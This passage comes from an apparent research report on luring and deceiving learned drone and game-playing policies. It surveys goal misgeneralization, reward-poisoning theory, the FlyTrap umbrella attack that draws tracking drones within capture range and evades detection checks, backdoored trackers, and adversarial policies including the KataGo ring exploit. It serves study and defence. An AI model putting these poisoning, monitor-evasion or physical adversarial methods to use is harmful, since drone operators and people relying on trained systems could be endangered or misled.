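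The old location of the cheese mattered more. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the effect of that distance had the same direction in all 13 networks. This finding is probably also more useful for luring, since a drone flies over most obstacles and its route is seldom much longer than a straight line.

### Editing the network and moving the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a point about halfway through the network, where it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations. In eleven of these channels, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these eleven channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared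 with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carried the position of the cheese, but also some other information.

Raising a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The control was partial, and it weakened for squares far from the usual route to the corner. The researchers measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 over all reachable squares when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures are per move, so an agent with a probability of 0.695 for each correct move would complete a ten-move route without a wrong turn less than 3% of the time.

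Putting the cheese on the chosen square worked better than either kind of edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find. So, at least with the editing methods they tried, being able to move one object gave more control than full access to the network's internals. But the cheese they moved was identical to the cheese in training. A dummy launcher only imitates a real one, so someone using it as a decoy would lose some of that advantage.

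The experiments show that an object or a place may attract a policy for reasons no designer intended. If the drone has learned to fly to the ends of tracks, the crew in the valley could wait at the end of an empty one without a dummy. A policy may also ignore an object its designers consider valuable, as the maze agent did with more than a quarter of the cheese. A perfect dummy in an open field might therefore fail even if the drone had not recognised it as fake.

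### How much variety removes the problem

Designers can break the link between goal and substitute by varying the training scenes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level then sought coins everywhere. The maze required more variation, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the region that held the cheese in training was quite large.

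*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy may learn nothing from rare exceptions. Suppose the launcher stands away from a track in 1% of training scenes. A policy that always flies to the ends of tracks loses at most 1% of the achievable reward, so a training run that stops within 1% of the best possible score may well end with that policy. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two tasks until about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the right one, while 1% was enough in a third task.

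They also tested training that concentrates on scenes with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those mazes in training. When such mazes made up 1% of the original mix, every version of the method taught the cheese task correctly, while ordinary training failed. In the task with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score poorly. The method can also only select scenes that the simulator can produce, so it won't find a launcher without a track if nobody modelled one.

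### Preferences that can be mapped

An opponent who knows that a policy has picked up unintended preferences still has to find out which ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how orderly such preferences are. They trained 108 agents in mazes to seek an object of a given shape and colour, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. If an agent is this orderly, an opponent could test it on some objects and predict its response to many others.

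These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the line of the right shape. A preference found in one network therefore can't be assumed in another. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second stage, even when the second object shared no features with the first.

Brown and Young built a simple model of how these values form. If x and g list the features of two objects, and the agent trains on g with no earlier preferences, the value it comes to place on x is proportional to

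x · SSᵀg,

where the matrix S describes how readily the network picks up each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. An object thus gains value by resembling the training goal in the features that the network learns most easily, and resemblance in other features adds little. On this model, a crude dummy with the right outline could beat a careful one with the right paint. The experiments used a single type of network in small mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals, so the model is a hypothesis where drones are concerned.

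### Larger agents

The best recent evidence from larger agents comes from robot arms. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They learn largely by copying demonstrations, so they fit only loosely under the definition of goal misgeneralization, which is based on reward. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*LIBERO-PRO*, 2025) changed the scenes in a standard simulated test on which such models succeed more than 90% of the time. When they moved the objects, success fell to nearly zero in most cases. The models also grasped an unrelated item in the target's place, or closed the gripper on empty air after the target had gone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to memorised movements, which is a cruder fault than pursuing a wrong goal.

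Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show that memorisation is only part of the explanation. They swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always went to where the object had been in training. The sixth, pi-0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. Yet pi-0.5's internal links between the object's name and the camera image followed the object to its new position.

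The researchers then blocked one route through the network at a time. By a stricter count, the network succeeded in 29 of 200 attempts with nothing blocked. Blocking the instruction's direct effect on the movements raised this to 64, while blocking its effect through the image lowered it to 0. The network had located the object and was using that information, but a remembered location usually overrode it. A correction based on this finding, which needed no retraining, raised the share of moved objects reached from 22.0% to 52.6% in a larger test. If an end-to-end drone policy worked this way, evidence that its network had detected a dummy would not show that the drone would fly to it.

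Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, found a different weakness in a physical robot arm. They put a single object on a table and asked for another, such as mustard when only ketchup was there. Three models of the pi family often picked up the wrong object more than 75% of the time. Vo and colleagues attribute this partly to training data that never included a request for something absent. A drone that had always trained with a target in view might similarly attack the best candidate available. If no real launcher were present, even a poor decoy might draw an attack, because it would not have to compete with a real target. This extrapolates from a tabletop experiment, and none of these studies tested it in the air.

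### Choosing the goal by changing the rewards

An attacker with access to training can choose the policy's goal through reward poisoning, instead of waiting for a useful flaw to arise by accident. Environment poisoning includes both reward poisoning and changes to the transition probabilities.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, start from the policy the attacker wants and look for the cheapest change to the MDP that makes it the agent's best choice. Comparing it with every alternative is hopeless. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than a million policies. They prove that it is enough to compare the attacker's policy with its neighbours, which differ from it in a single state. In this example there are 30. For each neighbour the requirement is

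ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π†{s; a}) + ε,

where π† is the attacker's policy, π†{s; a} is the same policy except that it takes action a in state s, ρ is the average reward per step after poisoning, and ε is a safety margin.

If the attacker changes only rewards, standard software can find the smallest change that meets these conditions, and a solution always exists. The upper limit on the size of that change grows with the advantage that the neighbours originally had over the attacker's policy. Changing the transitions is harder and sometimes can't produce the desired policy. In both cases the attacker has to know the original rewards and transitions, but not the agent's learning algorithm.

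A solution that always exists may still exceed the attacker's budget. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which a limited budget is enough in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. Some of these tasks resist poisoning unless the attacker has a large budget, even when the agent's learning method has no special protection.

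### Why an attacker who watches the learner is faster

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns while the attack is going on. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value Q(s, a) of each action in each state. After every step it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

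Here α sets how fast the agent learns, r is the true reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The attacker adds δ to the reward, and the size of δ can't exceed a limit Δ. A non-adaptive attacker fixes δ in advance for each kind of move. An adaptive attacker reads the agent's current table and adjusts δ to it.

The agent learns from fixed alterations only when it happens to visit the right states. If it explores by making occasional random moves, the number of steps it needs to try everything may grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attacker uses rewards to lead the agent to a state where it has something to teach, then moves on to the next without undoing the earlier lesson. The number of steps then grows only polynomially, and in grid worlds it grows at most with the square of the number of states. Going from 10 states to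 20 multiplies a square by 4 and an exponential such as eⁿ by about 22,000.

The result holds only if the attacker sees the agent's whole table, knows the environment, and cares about behaviour in only a few states, and if Δ is large. The exponential figure is an upper limit, though in tests on chains of 3 to 12 states the best non-adaptive attacks took roughly exponentially longer as the chains grew. On a chain of five states, the agent was off the attacker's policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps under a non-adaptive attack with Δ at 0.2, and for about 30 under an adaptive attack with Δ at 1. Part of that gap comes from the larger alterations, and with Δ at 0.1 adaptive attacks had no advantage.

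Very small alterations don't stop the agent from eventually learning the correct policy. This holds whenever Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, where g is the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best action in any state. On the five-state chain, this limit was only 0.0069, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

### If drones learn from records that count decoys as hits

The crew in the valley can't edit the drone's rewards, but its owner might corrupt them by mistake. Suppose the owner gives 10 points to each recorded strike that seems to have hit a launcher, then retrains the policy on the records. If a drone hits a dummy and the owner mistakes it for a launcher, that strike is recorded with 10 points when the true reward is zero or less. The effect on a drone has to be inferred, because the poisoning studies used small artificial tasks and stored data sets, and none retrained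 a drone on combat records.

The closest match in theory is learning from a stored batch of experience. Zhang, Ma and colleagues consider this case easier for an attacker than the one they studied, because all the data are available at once. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes an attack on the stored rewards of a team of agents that makes the attacker's policy the rational choice for every member. The crew has far less control, because it can't see the other records or set the size of the false reward, and it can add only records of drones that came to its dummies.

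Suppose that of 100 strikes on objects that look alike from the air, 40 hit launchers and 60 hit dummies. With correct records, such an object is worth 4 points on average, and the policy should learn to be wary of it. If the owner counts 50 of the dummies as hits, the average rises to 9 points, which is above the 8.57 points that the nearer decoy needed in the earlier example. The false records then keep the drone from learning that many of its targets are worthless.

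If the dummies share a feature that real launchers lack, such as an unusual net, retraining might also teach the drone to value that feature. Brown and Young's results give some reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. When two training goals shared a feature, their agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. A drone already trained on launchers might therefore assign most of the false credit to the features that launchers and dummies share.

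A crew that notes which dummies attract drones and builds more of them behaves somewhat like an adaptive attacker. The polynomial result doesn't apply here, because the crew sees flights but not the policy's internal values, its influence reaches the drones only when the owner retrains them, and a neural network isn't a table with one entry per state and action. At most, the result makes it plausible that a crew that adapts to what it sees will do better than one that always puts out the same dummies.

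It is unknown how many false records this would take. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the agent and corrupted only the reward for reaching a goal, turning it from positive to negative with a set probability. On 20-by-20 grids, a probability of 0.3 did lasting damage, and above 0.4 all the learned policies were wrong. For a drone, this would be like recording real hits as failures. False credit for hitting dummies leaves the reward for real launchers in place, so the 0.4 figure can't serve as an estimate for decoys.

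Most drones now in use have a network that only recognises objects, so they have no reward to corrupt. The records would still do damage, because the owner would add the picture of the dummy to the training set with the label "launcher", and the network would go on accepting such dummies as targets. An owner who identifies the dummies correctly can use the same pictures to train the drone to reject them. If the owner discovers the mistake late, retraining on corrected records may not remove all of its effects, since the goals that Brown and Young's agents learned first outlasted a second round of training.

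## How a tracking drone can be drawn towards its target

Consumer drones that film their owners pair a learned tracker with a distance controller. Someone can draw such a drone within reach by making it overestimate its distance from the person it is following, because it flies closer to restore its usual distance.

### From box to movement

When the user picks a person on the screen, the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a network called a single-object tracker proposes several boxes that might match the template and gives each a confidence score. The drone uses the box with the highest score, and its controller keeps that box in the middle of the picture and at its starting size. *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) describes this kind of control, and *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) calls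 it the most widely adopted strategy in real systems.

Box size can stand in for distance because things look smaller from farther away. In the simplest camera model, an object of height s at distance d fills

p = f × s / d

pixels, where f is a constant of the camera. Suppose f is 1,000 and the person is 1.8 metres tall. At 12 metres the person fills 150 pixels, so the drone will try to keep the box 150 pixels high.

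If the tracker draws the box at half the person's true height, the box at 12 metres is 75 pixels high, as a correct box would be at 24 metres, so the drone flies forward. At 9 metres the person is 200 pixels high and the box only 100, so the drone keeps going. It stops at 6 metres, where the person is 300 pixels high and the box is back to 150. In general, if the tracker draws the box at a fraction r of the true height, a drone that started at distance d₀ stops at r × d₀.

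| Box height as a share of the true height | Distance the box implies at the start | Where the drone stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | 12 m |
| 3/4 | 16 m | 9 m |
| 1/2 | 24 m | 6 m |
| 1/4 | 48 m | 3 m |
| 1/24 | 288 m | 0.5 m |

A moderate, steady error therefore brings the drone only part of the way. To bring it within arm's length, the box usually has to shrink further, relative to the person, as the drone approaches. The error also has to last in a closed loop, as the drone moves in response to the tracker. If the tracker recovered at 6 metres, it would draw a 300-pixel box and the drone would back away to 12 metres again.

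### Attacks that make a tracker lose or switch its target

Most attacks on trackers have had a simpler aim. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), a paper on drone trackers, describes the traditional objective as making the predicted box differ as much as possible from the true one. This objective doesn't specify the direction of the error. A box that is too large would make the drone back away, and a box in the wrong place would make it turn aside.

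Wiyatno and Xu designed posters that attract the tracker's box as a person walks in front of them, so that the person escapes. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) describes an attack that comes closer to producing the distance error, in which someone with access to training teaches the tracker to react to a printed pattern. In physical tests, the tracker drew boxes much smaller than the objects that carried the pattern. A drone steering by those boxes would have moved closer, but the tests used recorded phone video and didn't include a drone responding to the tracker.

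An attacker can also make the tracker follow someone else. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to disturb the mount that steadies a drone's camera. In simulation, the tracker switched to the attacker's chosen object in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. A drone that has switched follows its new target, which is a form of luring, but it still tries to keep its usual distance. The main version of the attack also assumes that the attacker has already attached a device to the drone.

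In the nearest forerunner of FlyTrap, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) steered a very small drone in flight. The drone's network estimates a person's position directly, without a bounding box. A second drone carried printed patches in front of the victim's camera to pull the victim along a chosen path. The victim's average distance from that path was 0.57 metres with only a person present, 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone, and 0.34 metres with both. These are modest gains on a path that swung only half a metre to either side, and the researchers attribute part of the improvement with both present to where the person happened to walk.

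### The FlyTrap threat model

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, presented the FlyTrap attack at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. The attacker is the person the drone is following, at a range of up to 20 metres, which is typical for consumer drones. The attacker opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the drone comes closer. The attacker does not touch the drone or interfere with its radio link.

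In the main version of the attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the tracking network. Xie and colleagues argue that someone could get this knowledge by buying the same model of drone and reverse-engineering it. The attacker also needs videos of people being tracked, but they don't have to show the person or place involved in the eventual attack.

The team chose an umbrella because it has a large, nearly flat surface, needs no power and looks ordinary outdoors. Earlier physical attacks had used television screens, sheets of paper and projectors. Paper is hard to see from the air, and a projector needs suitable light and a surface nearby.

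To make a pattern, a program repeatedly adjusts an image until the tracker responds with a small, high-confidence box. Control code typically ignores low-confidence boxes, so a pattern that merely confused the tracker would not draw the drone in. The team also simulated how the umbrella would look from a series of ever shorter distances and optimised the pattern for all of them, a method they call progressive distance-pulling.

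The first tests were digital, on recorded video. Patterns optimised for approach scored 53.6% on average over four tracking networks, against 33.9% for patterns without that optimisation and 36.0% for a photograph of the tracked person. When both the person and the place were new, the approach patterns scored 34.0% and the photographs 12.6%. The score averages success over many thresholds for box size and confidence, so it isn't the share of drones that would come closer.

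Xie and colleagues suggest that meeting a threshold of one half is enough to halve the drone's distance. That would be true if their video score measured the height of the box, but it measures area. A box with half the area is about 71% as high, so by the same camera model the drone would stop at about 71% of its starting distance. The physical tests avoid this problem because they measured distance directly.

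### What the 100% success rate means

For the white-box tests, the team built its own tracking drone and ran each of the four networks on it. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, in the same place and with the same person as in the training videos. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, and stopped when the box had regained its starting size. The team then recorded the drone's final position.

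A trial counted as a success if the final distance was within a set limit. The three limits were 9 metres, the range of a net gun; 6 metres, the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's paired cameras; and 0.5 metres, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella. All six combinations of network and pattern met the 9-metre limit in every trial, and five always met the 6-metre limit. The sixth met it in six out of seven trials (85.7%). The two combinations that used patterns optimised for approach reached 0.5 metres in every trial, and the other four never did.

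That difference fits the arithmetic above. The team filmed the printed umbrellas at different distances. With patterns made without the approach step, the tracker's box covered nearly the same share of the umbrella at each distance, so a drone would stop partway. With the approach patterns, that share kept falling as the camera came nearer.

The 9-metre result is weaker evidence because some trials began within 9 metres. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven did. The 0.5-metre result is much stronger evidence, but it rests on only seven trials per network. An attack that worked 65% of the time would succeed in all seven about once in every twenty sets of trials. A hand-held drone also can't overshoot, drift in the wind or brake for an obstacle. The tests therefore show that the tracker's error persists and grows during an approach, but only the tests on commercial drones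 cover actual flight.

### Three commercial drones

The team flew the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 ten times each, without knowledge of their software. The Mini started 12 metres away. The other two are set at the factory to follow from about 2 metres, so only the 0.5-metre limit was meaningful for them.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
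| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 of 10 |

In separate demonstrations, the team caught a Mini with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. A recording of the Mini's controller screen supports their explanation of the cause. It shows the box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella and the drone flying forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5.

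A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person was not enough. One of the failed patterns had a similar spread of light and dark to the successful one, so brightness probably does not explain the effect either.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed more often because they lack the Mini's checks on the tracking state. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors. Starting distance may also explain much of the difference. A drone that starts 2 metres away needs a box a quarter of the true height to come within 0.5 metres, while one that starts 12 metres away needs a box a twenty-fourth of the true height. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the three models by how easy they are to deceive.

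Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern had not been optimised for approach. In digital tests on networks the patterns had not been made for, those without the approach step scored 13.1%, against 4.0% for the approach patterns. The patterns that pulled a drone furthest therefore worked least well on other networks. The Mini's results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the drone's network may have to accept a weaker pull.

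### Misread distance and false targets

FlyTrap shows that an object in the scene can make a flying drone approach its opponent, even though the drone's software is intact and its tracker reports high confidence. As with a decoy, the drone's own pursuit carries it into danger. But a decoy in the earlier sense works by appearing more valuable than the alternatives, whereas the umbrella changes only how far away the current target seems. The drone must already be following the person holding the umbrella, who can draw it only towards the umbrella.

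The FlyTrap effect matters more for drones that watch or follow from a distance, such as police and surveillance aircraft, than for the strike drones now in use. A strike drone that has locked on to a launcher flies into it, so it does not keep a following distance that the effect could shorten. The effect would not help a crew with a dummy launcher, because their difficulty is getting the drone to choose the dummy.

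The attack has also been shown only at short range. The commercial flights began at 12 metres or less. On phone video, the umbrellas affected the tracker at 20 metres and in some cases at 30 or 40. Xie and colleagues mention police drones with powerful zoom cameras that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, but they did not test any. Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) quotes Xie as saying that the team chose the three models because they were state of the art in the consumer market and had a significant share of it.

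### Whether passers-by would notice

The team surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out how noticeable the attack would be. Participants first watched a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day. Of the 200, 116 didn't notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention to it. About 79% said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal.

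Participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight sold in shops. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, which put it joint third. Between 5% and 6% chose it as the most suspicious, and three people thought someone might use it for something illegal.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious, but the survey doesn't support this. Respondents were asked which umbrella was the most suspicious, so someone with doubts about several would have named only the worst. The survey also tested the reactions of bystanders, whereas a police officer watching the drone's video would see the followed person open an umbrella and aim it at the camera, and might well take over the controls.

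### Countermeasures

Some defences check whether the tracker's output is consistent over time or agrees with other evidence. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks, all designed for other kinds of attack, against ordinary FlyTrap patterns and patterns adapted to evade the checks.

PercepGuard raises an alarm if the tracker's box hasn't changed over the last ten frames the way a pedestrian's would. It caught 60.7% of ordinary attacks but only 2.8% of adapted ones. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object detector and a posture estimator. It caught 88.8% of ordinary attacks and 52.4% of adapted ones, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of harmless umbrellas.

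The third check, VisionGuard, flags abrupt changes in the drone's movement. It missed the attack at every setting the team tried, even settings that caused false alarms during normal tracking. This is weak evidence because the test used one simulated attack of about 130 frames, with the drone and the person moving along a single line. A plausible reason for the failure is that a drone approaching smoothly moves much as it would if the person were walking away.

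The adapted patterns lost little of their effect. On one network, the video score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% for patterns made to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4% for those made to evade VOGUES. But the attacker has to know which check the drone uses, and the team didn't test these patterns on the commercial drones.

Other defences would change the network or its input. Training on adversarial examples mainly addresses wrong labels, as do methods that guarantee a limit on errors, and Xie and colleagues know of no version of either made for single-object trackers. Altering each picture before the tracker sees it does little against a pattern optimised to survive many alterations. One defence for trackers cleans the image step by step, but it is too slow for a drone that must react in real time. DroneXL suggests checking the camera against other sensors before the drone acts, though this would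 be difficult on light consumer models.

### Uses the researchers consider legitimate

Xie and colleagues call the method an attack but don't assume that its user is a wrongdoer. Someone being stalked with a drone could use it to catch the aircraft, and the flight logs might then identify the pilot. The researchers also mention drones armed by criminals. The same umbrella would help a suspect escape a police or border drone, and could allow the aircraft to be captured and studied.

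The team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". The university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2026) quotes Xie as saying that operating such drones in public or in critical security settings "should be reconsidered" if it is that easy to seize control of them. The flights partly support that warning, because the two light drones came within reach of the umbrella in most attempts, but the Mini stayed outside net-gun range in four out of ten.

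## How attackers search for weaknesses in a trained policy

An attacker who has a copy of a trained policy can use a computer to search for its weaknesses. Such a search produced the FlyTrap umbrella patterns. A policy that makes hundreds of decisions in a row needs a longer search, but the set-up is similar. The attacker freezes the policy, which researchers call the victim, and decides what the attack may change, such as the pixels the victim receives or the moves of an opposing player. The attacker also needs a goal that a program can score. The program then tries attacks, keeps those that score well and varies them.

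Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, show why freezing the victim helps. In a game with two players, the next state depends on the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim always chooses b by the same policy π, the attacker can fold that choice into the transition probabilities:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s).

When the victim's policy is frozen, it becomes part of the environment, like the wind, and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with one decision-maker. Reinforcement learning can therefore train an opponent for a drone much as it trains the drone. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

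### Steering an agent by altering what it sees

Early attacks of this kind targeted agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested whether small alterations to every frame would mislead such agents. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) objected in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that most frames don't matter. In the tennis game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

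Their strategically timed attack picks out the frames that matter by measuring how strongly the agent prefers one action to another:

c(s) = (probability of the agent's favourite action) − (probability of its least favourite).

The attack alters the screen only when c(s) reaches a set threshold, so that the agent takes the action it ranks lowest. On average across five games, attacking 25% of the frames cut the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. Each pixel changed by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

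Lin and colleagues' other method, the enchanting attack, is meant to steer the agent into a state the attacker chooses, whereas a timed attack only makes it play badly. The target state is represented by the screen the agent should see a certain number of steps later. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts the screen that a series of actions would produce from the current one.

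A planner uses these predictions to find a route. It draws 2,000 random sequences of actions, predicts where each would end, and keeps the 400 that end closest to the target. It then draws new sequences similar to those 400 and repeats the process. After five rounds, it chooses the sequence that ends closest to the target as the plan.

The attack now alters the current screen to make the agent take the first action in the plan. After the game moves on by one step, the attacker discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the new screen. The new plan starts from where the agent actually is, even if the alteration didn't produce the intended action or the prediction was slightly wrong.

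To get targets that the agent could reach, Lin and colleagues saved the game, played a random series of actions and recorded the final screen. They then restored the saved game and tried to steer the agent to that screen. They did this from ten points in each game, with targets between 1 and 120 steps away. For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack reached its headline success rate of more than 70% in three of the five games, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted screens were less accurate.

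Even for those three games, the figure is hard to interpret. An attempt counted as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target screen, pixel by pixel. Much of an Atari screen stays the same during play, so two screens can be close even when the player's character is in different places. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an agent that wasn't attacked would have ended up equally close.

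### Why a decoy is a harder attack

The enchanting attack has the same aim as luring. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker intercepts the image between the screen and the network and alters it at every step, with the ability to change any pixel. The attacker also needs access to the victim's network to compute the changes. The agent doesn't need to value anything at the destination, because each altered image only has to trigger one action.

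A crew places its dummy launcher once, before the drone arrives, and that object has to keep attracting the drone throughout its approach. An opponent who could alter the drone's video would have little need for a dummy. The 70% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a decoy would work.

The planning half of the attack carries over better. A crew could use predicted flight paths to decide where a decoy would have the most effect. But the predictions were least accurate in the games with random enemies, and many things on a battlefield move unpredictably.

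### Opponents that only move their own bodies

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, points out that other drivers can influence the camera image of a self-driving car but can't "add noise to arbitrary pixels, or make a building disappear". Gleave and colleagues therefore limited their attacker to what an ordinary player can do. Their adversarial policy controls one simulated robot and tries to beat another, which follows a fixed policy. It can watch the victim act but has no access to the victim's network.

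Another team had trained the victim policies by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, for between 680 and 1,360 million steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the adversary caused the runner to fall by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant typical value.

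| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained by self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% at most |

The runner needed to see an ordinary blocker to get past it, but did far better against the adversary when it couldn't see its opponent. The adversary must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, because a blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shoot-out, though, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so some of the adversary's success there may have needed no skill.

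In a sumo contest, where falling would have lost the game at once, the search produced a different strategy. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts. Against two other victims it won 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did much worse against four-legged robots than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because a four-legged victim observes only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid, so the adversary has less to manipulate. However, a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

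Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When half of this extra training was against ordinary blockers, the runner still handled them fairly well. But a new search found another adversary, which tripped the runner and won at least as often as the old one. Gleave and colleagues consider this some progress because the new adversary had to use physical contact. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes a method in which the attacker also learns to imitate its victim, and reports that victims retrained against the resulting adversaries also became better at resisting adversaries produced by other methods.

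The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments lost their balance, whereas a lured drone flies competently to the wrong place. This is partly because they rewarded the adversary for winning, not for controlling where the victim ended up. The same method would work with a reward for bringing the victim to a chosen spot, but they didn't test one.

### How a superhuman Go program walks into a trap

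In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo has a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it can also search through thousands of possible positions before each move.

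Wang and colleagues could put any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but their attack didn't use the network's internal numbers, so their access fell between black-box and white-box. Their adversary began with a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

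The search first found a way to exploit the scoring. The adversary left a few stones in territory that KataGo had practically won and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the rules in use, KataGo got no points for that territory because the stones were still there. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

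They repeated the search against the corrected program and found a much deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring in time to defend it, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
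|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates are rough because each is based on 50 games, but they show that searching many more positions reduces the weakness without removing it. Finding the attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

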